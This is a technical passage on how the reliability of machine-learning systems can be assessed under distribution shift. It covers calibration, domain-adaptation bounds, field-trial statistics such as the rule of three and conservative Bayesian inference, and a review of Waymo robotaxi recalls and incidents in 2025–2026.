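A train-test split removes only the overlap it was designed to remove. Zech and colleagues put each NIH and Mount Sinai patient in either the training data or the test data, but not both. Their score of 0.931 was still misleading, because the test patients came from the same two hospitals as the training patients, with the same tokens and the same difference in pneumonia rates. The test had 30,450 images, but for estimating how the model would do at another hospital, it was a sample of only two hospitals, both already in the training data.

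Field tests can have this flaw as well, as Maven's first trial did, even though their conditions are real.

Scores don't always fall at a new site. Zech and colleagues note that a model could do better on outside data if, for example, a doctor had picked clear cases and labelled them carefully, while the original hospital's labels contained many errors. A good result at one outside hospital may therefore partly reflect an easy test set.

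### Confidence on unfamiliar inputs

A model's confidence may not fall when its accuracy does, as the overconfident Air Force program showed. Operators therefore can't rely on catching these failures by checking low-confidence answers by hand. A typical image classifier converts its internal scores into percentages that add up to 100 across the classes it knows. The top percentage reflects how much better one class fits than the others, so it can be high even if none of them fits.

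Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, measured how confidence changes as images become less familiar. They applied 16 types of distortion, each at five strengths, to the test images of ImageNet and of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each distortion they sorted a model's answers into groups by confidence and calculated the calibration error:

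calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |accuracy in the group − average confidence in the group|

A model whose confidence matches its accuracy in every group has a calibration error of zero. The table gives the error each method exceeded on the worst quarter of the distortions.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 29 points | 16 points |
| Temperature scaling | 18 points | 13 points |
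| Ensemble of ten networks | 11 points | 5 points |

Temperature scaling is a common correction that divides the model's internal scores by a single number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on held-out data. It worked well on undistorted images but much less well on strongly distorted ones. In a separate test on advertising data with some inputs scrambled, it made the probabilities worse than the uncorrected model's.

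An ensemble averages the answers of several networks trained from different random starts. It probably does better because underspecification makes the networks disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, and averaging conflicting answers lowers the ensemble's confidence. Pairs of the ResNet-50 copies that D'Amour and colleagues trained gave different answers for about 25% of ImageNet pictures and 51% of ObjectNet pictures of the same kinds of object. But if all the networks have learned the same shortcut, they can agree on a wrong answer, and the ensemble will be confident in it.

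Ovadia and colleagues found that every method they tried became less well calibrated as the test data shifted further from the training data. Their networks are small by current standards, so the size of these errors may be different in newer models.

Medical models show the same problem when real sites and devices differ. D'Amour and colleagues compared two copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies' calibration was nearly identical on the four camera types in their training data but clearly different on a fifth. Zech and colleagues measured the calibration slope of networks that estimate pneumonia risk. The slope is 1 when predicted risks are spread out by the right amount. It was 0.047 for a network that moved from Mount Sinai to NIH and 10.4 for one that moved the other way. The first network's estimates were spread far too widely and the second's far too narrowly,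 as one would expect given how much pneumonia rates differed between the sites.

### The Ben-David bound

Theorists have tried to work out how bad the error in a new place can get. They call the place that supplied the training data the source and the new place the target. The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For any model h of a given type:

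target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

The term d measures the divergence between the inputs in the two places. Two models of this type may disagree with each other at different rates on source inputs and on target inputs. Half of d is the largest difference between those two rates across all such pairs of models, so it lies between 0 and 1.

The term λ (lambda) is the source error plus the target error of the best joint model, the single model for which that sum is lowest. Concept shift can make λ large, because no single model can be right in both places if the same armoured car is friendly in one and hostile in the other.

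The proof takes three steps:

1. Whenever h is wrong on a target input, either the best joint model is wrong too or the two models disagree. So the target error of h is at most the best joint model's target error plus the rate at which the two disagree on the target.
2. By the definition of d, that rate is at most their rate of disagreement on the source plus ½d.
3. They can disagree on a source input only if at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement on the source is at most the sum of their source errors.

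The bound is the sum of these three terms, so with a source error of 5%, ½d of 10 points and λ of 4 points, the target error would be at most 19%.

In practice the bound rarely gives a usable number, partly because calculating λ requires labelled data from the target. Anyone with enough of those labels could measure the model's target error directly. No training method removes this need for information about the target. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, explains that two targets can be consistent with the same source data and still need different answers, so a model that has learned only from the source can't be right in both.

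Because neural networks are so flexible, the divergence can also be too large for the bound to be useful. Ben-David and colleagues suggest estimating divergence by training a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the divergence. The network that Zech and colleagues trained to identify the hospital could tell NIH from Mount Sinai almost perfectly, which puts ½d close to 1. The bound then allows an error of 100% at Mount Sinai. But a pneumonia network trained only at NIH had an AUC of 0.695 at Mount Sinai, just moderately lower than its 0.750 at NIH.

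Estimating d from a limited number of images adds another term:

4 × √((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

Here m is the number of unlabelled images from each place, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and v is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that this type of model can label in every possible way. Suppose v is 7 million, about the number of parameters in the networks that Zech and colleagues used, and m is 100,000. The extra term is then about 165. An error rate can never exceed 1, so the bound gives no information about the error.

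Later versions of the bound have similar problems. Breitholtz and Johansson reviewed 25 published bounds in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks* (2023) and found that none of the original papers had calculated the full value of its bound. They then calculated four bounds for digit images and chest X-rays under favourable conditions, with pure covariate shift and no target inputs that were impossible in the source. All four still allowed an error above 100%. Some became informative after they used part of the training data to set a better starting point for the calculation. But this relied on assuming covariate shift, which nobody can confirm from source labels and unlabelled target data.

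### When source accuracy predicts target accuracy

Experimental results are more hopeful than the bound. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained thousands of models of many types and plotted each model's target accuracy against its source accuracy. After they rescaled the axes, the points often fell close to a straight line. For models trained on satellite images taken up to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018, the line explained 98% of the variation in target accuracy. For wildlife cameras at new locations, it explained 88% for models first trained on ImageNet and 54% for models trained from scratch.

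Target accuracy was usually lower than source accuracy, but by a predictable amount. Miller and colleagues offer a simple theory of why, in which a shift weakens the useful signal in the inputs relative to the noise. In this theory, if each accuracy is converted to its corresponding number of standard deviations on a bell curve, the shift multiplies that number by a constant. If the constant is 0.7, a model with 95% source accuracy drops to about 88%, and one with 99% drops to about 95%.

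The model that is more accurate in the original test environment will probably be more accurate in a new one. An operator can use this to choose between models, but not to predict how accurate the chosen model will be. The slope of the line relating accuracy in the two environments differs from one shift to another, and finding it requires labelled data from the new environment.

The pattern also does not hold in some important cases. Miller and colleagues tested models that look for breast cancer in images of tissue, using slides from a hospital that had supplied no training data and whose staining and imaging methods differed. Models that were 95% accurate on slides from the original hospitals scored from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new ones. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. The line also fitted poorly when the researchers added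 random noise to CIFAR-10 images, where it explained only 44% of the variation. When they gave the noise the same statistical structure as the images, the figure rose to 93%.

The relationship can even reverse. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that when data are noisy and contain many irrelevant features, models that are more accurate on source data can be less accurate on target data.

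Accuracy on the line is compatible with underspecification because the two findings concern different comparisons. Miller and colleagues compared models whose source accuracy varied widely, from simple classifiers to the best networks of the time. D'Amour and colleagues compared copies with almost the same source accuracy. A line can fit the whole range of models well and still be a poor predictor of how those tied at the top will rank in a new environment. Developers making a final choice are usually comparing models that are tied in this way.

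The theory behind the line also assumes that the shift does not depend on the particular models. Miller and colleagues note that the pattern can fail if an adversary who knows the models chooses the shift. This is a real possibility for military systems, because an enemy who learns which cues a detector uses can change those cues.

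## How much can a field test without failures prove?

A field trial without failures, which developers often cite as evidence that a system is ready, can support only an upper limit on the failure rate. That limit depends on the number of runs and applies only to the conditions in which they took place.

### The rule of three

Suppose a delivery robot has the same probability p of failing on every run, and the runs are independent. The probability that it completes n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a failure-free trial would have had only a 5% chance:

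(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

Under the rule of three, n runs without a failure give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n on the failure rate, so 300 runs give a bound of 1%. Zhao and colleagues explain in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) that if the true rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This is a weaker claim than a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 1%.

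Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, point out that 10 safe landings out of 10 and 200 out of 200 give the same success rate but very different confidence. The exact upper bounds on the failure rate are 26% and 1.5%. (For only ten runs, 3/n is a poor approximation.)

Nuclear engineers have used this kind of calculation for decades. *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) describes the computer that shuts down the reactor at Sizewell B, a British power station. Testers put it through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 emergencies. IEC 61508, the standard behind such tests, requires that the test cases occur in the same proportions as in service, that the runs are independent,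 and that someone would notice any failure.

Field trials of AI systems can easily break all of these conditions. Failures, for example, can be hard to notice. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that can make a driverless car brake. If the car brakes and no accident follows, the braking may have been unnecessary, so analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened without it. They also show that logs which record failures without separating false alarms from missed hazards can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when analysts try to use the logs cautiously.

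The count must also restart when the system changes. In nuclear testing, if the software fails, engineers correct it and repeat the whole series. The Maven team refined its algorithm six times during its first trial, so only the video processed after the last refinement would have counted towards n.

### How many miles would a driverless car need?

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the American research institute RAND, applied the same reasoning to driverless cars, with each mile as a run. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, they would have to drive

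3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years.

This is a minimum, because a fleet as safe as human drivers would probably have some deaths over that distance. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating the cars' death rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths. At the human rate, the cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to have that many, which would take the same fleet 400 years.

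Less severe events need far fewer miles. People reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles in 2013, so about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough to match that rate. Victor, Kusano and colleagues reported that Waymo's cars drove their first million miles with nobody at the wheel and no reported injuries. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 300 injuries per 100 million miles, about four times the human figure. A fleet exactly as safe as the average human driver would have had a 46% chance of the same result. (This takes the national average as the benchmark, though Waymo drove only in parts of California and Arizona.)

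*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Chambers, 2025), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes an argument about these estimates. Derek Jones, a software researcher, called the 400-year figure "just silly" because 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini of City St George's, University of London, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a company can show before mass use, when it has only a test fleet. Both are right, but Jones's fleet could collect the evidence only by exposing the public to the risk being assessed.

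### The bound applies only to the tested mix

Like its accuracy, a system's overall failure rate is a weighted sum over the conditions it meets:

failure rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₖfₖ

Here fᵢ is the failure rate in condition i and wᵢ is the share of runs in that condition. Suppose the delivery robot fails on 0.2% of runs on dry ground and 10% of runs on snow. Its failure rate is 0.2% in an all-dry trial, but in a winter when 40% of runs are on snow, it is 0.6 × 0.2% + 0.4 × 10%, or about 4.1%.

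A trial that includes a little snow may still miss the problem. If six of 300 runs are on snow, the chance of seeing no failure on snow is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. The chance of seeing no failure in the whole trial is about 30%, and in that case the operator would report an upper bound of 1%. That bound is correct for the trial's mix of conditions, where the true failure rate is 0.4%, but the winter rate is four times the bound.

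Bishop and Povyakalo worked out how to adjust the bound for a new mix. Their approximate formula for 95% confidence is:

new bound ≈ 3 × the largest value of wᵢ / nᵢ

where wᵢ is now the share of condition i in the new environment and nᵢ is the number of failure-free test runs in it. The formula assumes the worst case that fits the results, in which all the failures come from the condition with the fewest tests for its importance. For the robot this is snow. Six runs without failure can't rule out a failure rate on snow of up to 39%, and 40% of runs are on snow, so the exact bound for the winter is about 16%. If the trial had included no snow at all, the bound would be about 41%, because the robot might fail on every snowy run.

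Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 tests, of which only six cover one type of emergency. If that type rises from 0.2% of emergencies to 10.2%, the upper bound rises about 40-fold, from 0.1% to 4%. Adding 300 tests of that type, which is 10% more testing, lowers the bound to about 0.2%. Similarly, the robot's operator could restore the 1% bound for the winter with 120 failure-free runs on snow. If the robot's true failure rate on snow were 10%, it would almost certainly fail during those runs, and the operator would learn about the problem before winter.

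This method works only if the operator knows which conditions matter and how common they will be. It also treats each condition as uniform, although "snow" could mean powder, slush or ice. *CUBICS* (2026) applies a similar method to driverless systems, estimating a separate failure probability for each situation. Dividing the conditions more finely makes the estimates more relevant but leaves fewer test runs for each one.

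An older method, from Bishop's *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (2002), doesn't require a list of conditions. It adjusts the reliability bound according to how often each segment of a program's code runs in the new use. This probably wouldn't help much with a neural network, which typically runs the same code on an image with snow as on one without.

### Repeated runs on one site and day

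The rule of three also assumes that each run is an independent chance to fail. Suppose the robot made its 300 runs on one path, 30 on each of ten days. Within a day, every run has the same ground, the same parked cars and much the same light. If the robot gets past a puddle at nine o'clock, it will probably get past it again at ten.

In the extreme case, conditions on the day fully determine the result, so the robot either passes every run that day or fails every run. The trial then has ten independent observations instead of 300, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%. For cases in between, survey statisticians use a rough correction:

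effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of runs per day and ρ is the correlation between the results of two runs on the same day. If ρ is 0.2, the 300 runs are worth about 44, and the bound is about 7%.

A trial without failures can't be used to estimate ρ, because every run had the same result. The operator has to take ρ from other trials or estimate it by judgement. More days at the same site would increase the effective number of days, but the trial would still have sampled only one site.

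Independence is easier to defend for a reactor protection system, which resets to the same state after each shutdown. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, think independence is a tolerable approximation for car journeys if accidents are rare. But they warn against using a summer's driving to predict winter safety, and note that a single test vehicle cannot sample every region where a fleet will operate. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, instead include the assessor's doubts about independence when calculating the bound.

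### Failure modes that have not appeared yet

When a trial does produce failures, the log gives some information about failure modes that nobody has seen yet. The Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing, is:

share of future failures from unseen modes ≈ (modes seen exactly once) / (failures logged)

Suppose the robot fails 40 times in a trial of 2,000 runs. Five failure modes account for 32 of the failures, and the other eight each come from a mode seen only once. About 8/40, or 20%, of future failures should then be of kinds the trial did not record. The robot should fail in a new way on about 8 runs in 2,000, or 0.4%.

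To see why this works, suppose mode j occurs with probability pⱼ on each run. The chance that it does not appear in n runs and then appears on the next is pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ. The chance that it appears exactly once in n runs is npⱼ(1 − pⱼ)ⁿ⁻¹. For rare modes, the second expression is almost exactly n times the first. Summed over all modes, the second expression is the expected number of modes seen once, so dividing the observed number by n estimates the probability that the next run reveals a new mode.

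The estimate covers only the conditions in the trial, so eight rare failures on dry ground can't be used to estimate the risk in snow. It also depends on how engineers sort failures. If they treat "person crouching" and "person crouching in shadow" as separate modes, more modes will appear only once. If there were no failures, there is nothing to sort, so the operator can only use the rule of three.

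Philip Koopman, a specialist in driverless car safety, argues that rare failure modes can limit what testing and fixing can achieve. If the modes have a heavy-tailed distribution, much of the total risk comes from a very large number of modes that are each very rare, so fixing the ones that turn up barely reduces the risk.

Two systems can both fail once in 1,000 runs but have very different numbers of failure modes. The first might have 10 modes, each with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per run, and the second 10,000 modes, each with a probability of 1 in 10 million. In a trial of 30,000 runs, each system fails about 30 times. If engineers then fix every mode they saw, the first system's failure rate falls by about 95%, because most of its modes appeared in the trial. The second's falls by about 0.3%, because engineers have fixed only about 30 of its 10,000 modes. Engineers can distinguish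 the systems before any fixes with Good–Turing estimation, which uses the number of modes that appeared exactly once. Few of the first system's modes will have appeared only once, while nearly all of the second's failures will have come from different modes.

Conventional software shows a similar pattern. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite data from several large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. They also followed a command and control system as engineers fixed its faults. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost 12-fold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. These are faults in hand-written code. The failure modes of a neural network may follow a different distribution, which would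 have to be measured and may vary between systems.

### What earlier evidence can add

Testing alone cannot feasibly show that a system meets the most demanding safety targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a flight system allowed at most a one in a billion chance of failing in ten hours. Even if engineers ran 10,000 copies at once, they would expect to wait 114 years for the first failure. Butler and Finelli also examined whether engineers could save time by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. They fitted a trend to six experimental programs and found that it would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years to discover the last bug that had to be removed.

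Assessors therefore need to combine test results with what they already knew, such as how carefully engineers built the system and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian inference starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the failure rate before the trial, and updates it with the results. But few people could justify a complete distribution. If they choose one for mathematical convenience, the answer may depend on details they never meant to assert.

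Strigini, Peter Bishop, Xingyu Zhao and others have developed conservative Bayesian inference to deal with this. The assessor states only a belief they can defend, such as "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is smaller than 10⁻³", an example from Zhao and colleagues' *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). The method then considers every prior that fits the statement and uses the one that gives the lowest confidence after the trial.

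For a trial without failures, the worst case is easy to find. Let b be the failure rate that the system must not exceed, and let ε be the lower rate that the assessor believes it achieves. The worst prior puts the favourable probability at exactly ε and all the rest just above b, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. After n failure-free runs:

odds after the trial = odds before × ((1 − ε) / (1 − b))ⁿ

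The table applies this to the delivery robot. The operator wants 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most 1%, and starts with some confidence that it is at most 0.1%.

| Confidence before the trial | Failure-free runs needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 326 |
| 80% | 173 |
| 90% | 83 |
| 95% | 0 |

The rule of three requires about 300 runs for the same bound, although its 95% has a different meaning. Bishop and colleagues report a similar reduction in required testing for driverless cars. An assessor who is 90% confident that the cars are 100 times safer than the human benchmark needs 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million. That is still far more than a test fleet can easily drive, and 90% confidence that the cars are that safe would be hard to justify.

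Bishop and colleagues therefore suggest a more modest claim, about the chance of an accident in a limited period ahead. Suppose an assessor is 82% sure that a vehicle's software has no fault that could cause an accident. After any period without accidents, the method gives 95% confidence that another period of the same length will also be free of accidents. For the same confidence about a period ten times as long, the assessor would have to be 93% sure at the start. The worst case is a fault rare enough to have stayed hidden so far but common enough to show up later.

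A growing fleet uses up this margin faster. If confidence starts at 92%, one accident-free year justifies about five more years of driving for a fleet of constant size. That falls to about a year and a half if the company adds vehicles at a steady rate, because the later years involve much more driving.

Bishop and colleagues think the method suits a few vehicles doing a simple job in a mine or factory. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) rejects the idea that the software in cars on public roads could be free of faults, because that software relies on imperfect machine learning. An assessor can assume a very low failure rate instead of zero, but the prediction then holds only for a short time.

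### Carrying confidence into changed conditions

These calculations assume that the system and its conditions of use stay the same. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) examines how far a failure-free record in one situation, A, can support confidence in another, B, where the system, its environment or both have changed. The assessor has to supply a probability, φ, that B is no less safe than A.

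The results depend on exactly what φ means. If φ is a general statement, such as that systems built like B usually turn out at least as safe as systems built like A, a longer failure-free record for A can eventually lower confidence in B. In one example, confidence in B rose until A's record reached about 500 million uses, then began to fall. This happens because the worst-case prior includes the possibility that A is excellent and B misses its target, and a very long record makes an excellent A more likely.

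This odd result disappears if the assessor gives a probability φ that B is at least as safe as A, and φ doesn't depend on A's true failure rate. That would be reasonable if, for instance, B is A with an independent safety monitor added. More good experience with A then always helps, but it can't raise confidence in B above φ until someone tests B itself. After a very long record at A, φ replaces the prior confidence in the table. With φ at 90%, the robot's operator would still need 83 failure-free runs in the new situation to reach 95% confidence.

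The condition is hard to meet for the changes of environment that matter most here. A robot moved from snow to dry ground might meet it. But nobody could defend a high φ for a robot moved from dry ground to snow, so even thousands of test runs on dry ground would add little confidence.

### Do priors import the conclusion?

A critic can object that an assessor who uses a prior is assuming the conclusion. The table partly supports this, since an operator who begins at 95% confidence needs no trial. Engineers have also been badly overconfident before launches. Bishop and colleagues mention that early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and that the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

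Strigini accepts in the exchange quoted by Chambers that confidence after safe operation "depends heavily" on confidence before it. He argues that nobody builds a vehicle without taking precautions, so treating it as a complete unknown is unrealistic. The conservative method also lets others challenge the prior. A regulator who thinks 90% is too generous can enter 80% and see that the robot needs 173 runs instead of 83. The rule of three also requires judgement, because somebody has to decide that the runs were independent and the mix of conditions was right.

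Chambers makes a more basic objection that any claim based on safe operating hours becomes invalid when engineers change a line of code or a parameter in a neural network. *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?* makes the milder claim that each software update or expansion into a new area can weaken predictions from past data. Strigini agrees that the assumption of no change is normally wrong, but considers the calculation a useful check, because evidence that would be too weak even if nothing changed is certainly too weak when something does.

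This is a good defence of using the method to reject claims, but a weaker defence of using it to approve a system for a new environment. For approval, the prior needs support from evidence relevant to that environment, such as runs on snow at another site. Careful engineering and a summer without failures are not enough, because a robot that fails on one snowy run in ten could have had both.

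## What did wide deployment of robotaxis reveal?

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by June 2026, according to its safety page. About 89% of those miles were in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. The company has expanded to many other cities and to freeways.

Much of what went wrong is public because US companies must report crashes and safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Many of these reports concern recalls, which for robotaxis usually mean a software update or a new limit on where the cars may drive. The cars often stay in service.

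### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars in Austin repeatedly slowed or stopped for such buses and then drove past them.

Waymo explained in a recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), why some of its cars stopped for school buses and then drove on. Its software is designed to keep cars from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. A version released on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes calculated that a waiting car was in the school bus's way, and moved the car on. Waymo recorded the first such event on 22 September, found the cause in October, and updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

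In a letter of 20 November, Austin ISD (2025) told Waymo that it had recorded 19 violations since the school year began. Five came after 5 November, when Waymo assured the district that updates were in place. Some of those five cars may not yet have received the update. But *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reported that the count had reached 23 by late January, and violations had continued after the December recall.

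The August release can't be the whole explanation. Schools in Atlanta had recorded six similar cases since May 2025, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025), so at least one probably came before the release. In another case, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus, and its software sent a remote worker in Michigan a prompt asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, according to a preliminary account by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

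NHTSA opened a review of the fix on 9 November 2026 because most of the incidents the agency knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing it. Waymo responded that it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's software treats a dead traffic light as a four-way stop, but it sometimes sends a remote worker a request for confirmation before the car crosses. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dead traffic lights that day. However, the surge in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

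SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled. But Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). SFCTA's figure probably counts stoppages rather than cars. In ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, officials cite nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, so some cars must have stopped more than once.

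People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. SFCTA also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

This can happen even if each car works as designed. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 cars, each with a 1% chance of needing help in any minute, and 20 remote workers who each handle one request a minute. If the cars need help independently, about 10 requests arrive each minute, and more than 20 arrive only about once in 600 minutes. But if the lights go out and 100 cars send requests in the same minute, the last car waits five minutes, even if no more requests arrive.

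Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stalls looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended service as soon as the trouble began. The robotaxis also blocked each other. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, a technology law centre, clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately.

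Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages. It has since given the software information about regional power cuts so that cars cross dark junctions with less hesitation. In March 2026, it also told city supervisors that it had given its emergency hotline staff more training and begun sorting problems by priority. It would not disclose the ratio of remote workers to cars, so outsiders can't estimate how large an event would overwhelm the service again.

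### The flooded road in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. The software detected water that might be too deep to cross but slowed the car without stopping it, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept the car away, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Nobody was hurt.

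The software detected the water but did not respond to it correctly, so a test that scored only detection would have counted this as a success.

Waymo recalled 3,791 cars, with software dating as far back as March 2022. On the day of the incident, the company narrowed the cars' operational design domain, using weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads that might flood. It was still developing a permanent fix when it filed the recall. In May it also paused service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*), so the first restrictions were probably too narrow.

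### Closed freeway lanes and the California ban

Waymo had been testing on California freeways since at least August 2024 and began carrying passengers on them in November 2025, according to UA.News' *California bans Waymo from freeway trips*. The first serious trouble came on 11 and 19 April 2026, when Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones six times in all. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how the cars handled closures.

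On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributed this to software that sometimes did not recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, Elliot Slade, a passenger in one May incident, described signs, flashing lights and police ahead as the car sped up.

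Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided in June to recall 3,871 cars. The recall's new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight relative to other hazards, and slow the car if it might be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for remote workers to help a car that had entered one. Freeway driving began to resume on 25 June.

The problem came back in the autumn. A later Waymo filing, summarised in Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, lists eight cases of cars entering closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Waymo tightened its restrictions on 6 November, but three more cars entered a coned-off construction area on 9 November.

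Two of the autumn incidents led to a freeway ban. On 5 November three Waymo cars drove into a construction zone on US Route 101, and the next day a car in San Francisco tried to pass highway patrol cars running a traffic break. In a traffic break, police weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back the vehicles behind them (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets that day, but continued freeway tests with a specialist behind the wheel.

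Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, each covering 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on the remedy the next day, according to CNA's *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The other followed a crash on 8 May at a junction where police were directing traffic. The car stopped at an officer's signal, but passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer. The software did not keep following the signal, so when the junction looked clear, the car drove on and hit another vehicle. Waymo had finished installing a fix by 6 November.

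In December 2026, Waymo extended rides for unaccompanied teenagers to several more cities, including San Antonio, according to FOX 13 News' *Waymo expands driverless rides to teens in Tampa, other U.S. cities*.

### Would longer trials in the first cities have found these problems?

The table sorts the problems by their main cause. The last column is an inference from the filings and news reports, with Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles as the original cities.

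| Problem | Main cause | Would a longer trial in the original cities probably have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Passing school buses | A software change, plus at least one human error | Only if it used the new software |
| Stalling in the power cut | Many cars meeting one event together | Not with a small fleet |
| Driving into floodwater | A rare event, first reported in a new city | Perhaps, after a long wait |
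| Entering closed freeway lanes | A new road type | Yes, if it included freeways |
| Trying to pass a traffic break | A rare event on a new road type | Perhaps, if it included freeways |
| Forgetting a hidden officer's signal | A rare event on ordinary streets | Probably |

A new city was not clearly the main cause of any of these incidents. The flood comes closest, but Phoenix roads also flood in summer storms. Waymo's cars had driven tens of millions of miles there on the recalled software, so a longer trial might have taken years to reveal the fault.

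The closed freeway lanes are a clearer example of what narrow testing misses. All 13 cases in the June recall happened in Phoenix or the Bay Area, where Waymo had the most experience. But that experience was mainly on city streets, where a car is less likely to encounter a closed ramp or a long row of cones beside fast traffic, so more miles there would have revealed little about the problem.

The school bus fault arrived with Waymo's August 2025 software, so no amount of earlier driving could have revealed it. Even a trial of the new version could have missed it if violations were rare. Waymo's chief safety officer told a local news station that its cars encounter thousands of school buses a week nationwide, and Austin was recording about 1.5 violations a week. If one encounter in 1,000 leads to a violation, a trial with 100 encounters has a 90% chance of recording none. Violations can also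 go unnoticed. Austin's school buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles, and a city without them might have had similar failures but fewer reports.

The power cut is a different case, because driving more miles with a few cars would not have tested the remote workers' capacity. To test that, Waymo would have needed a large fleet, or a drill in which many cars send requests at once.

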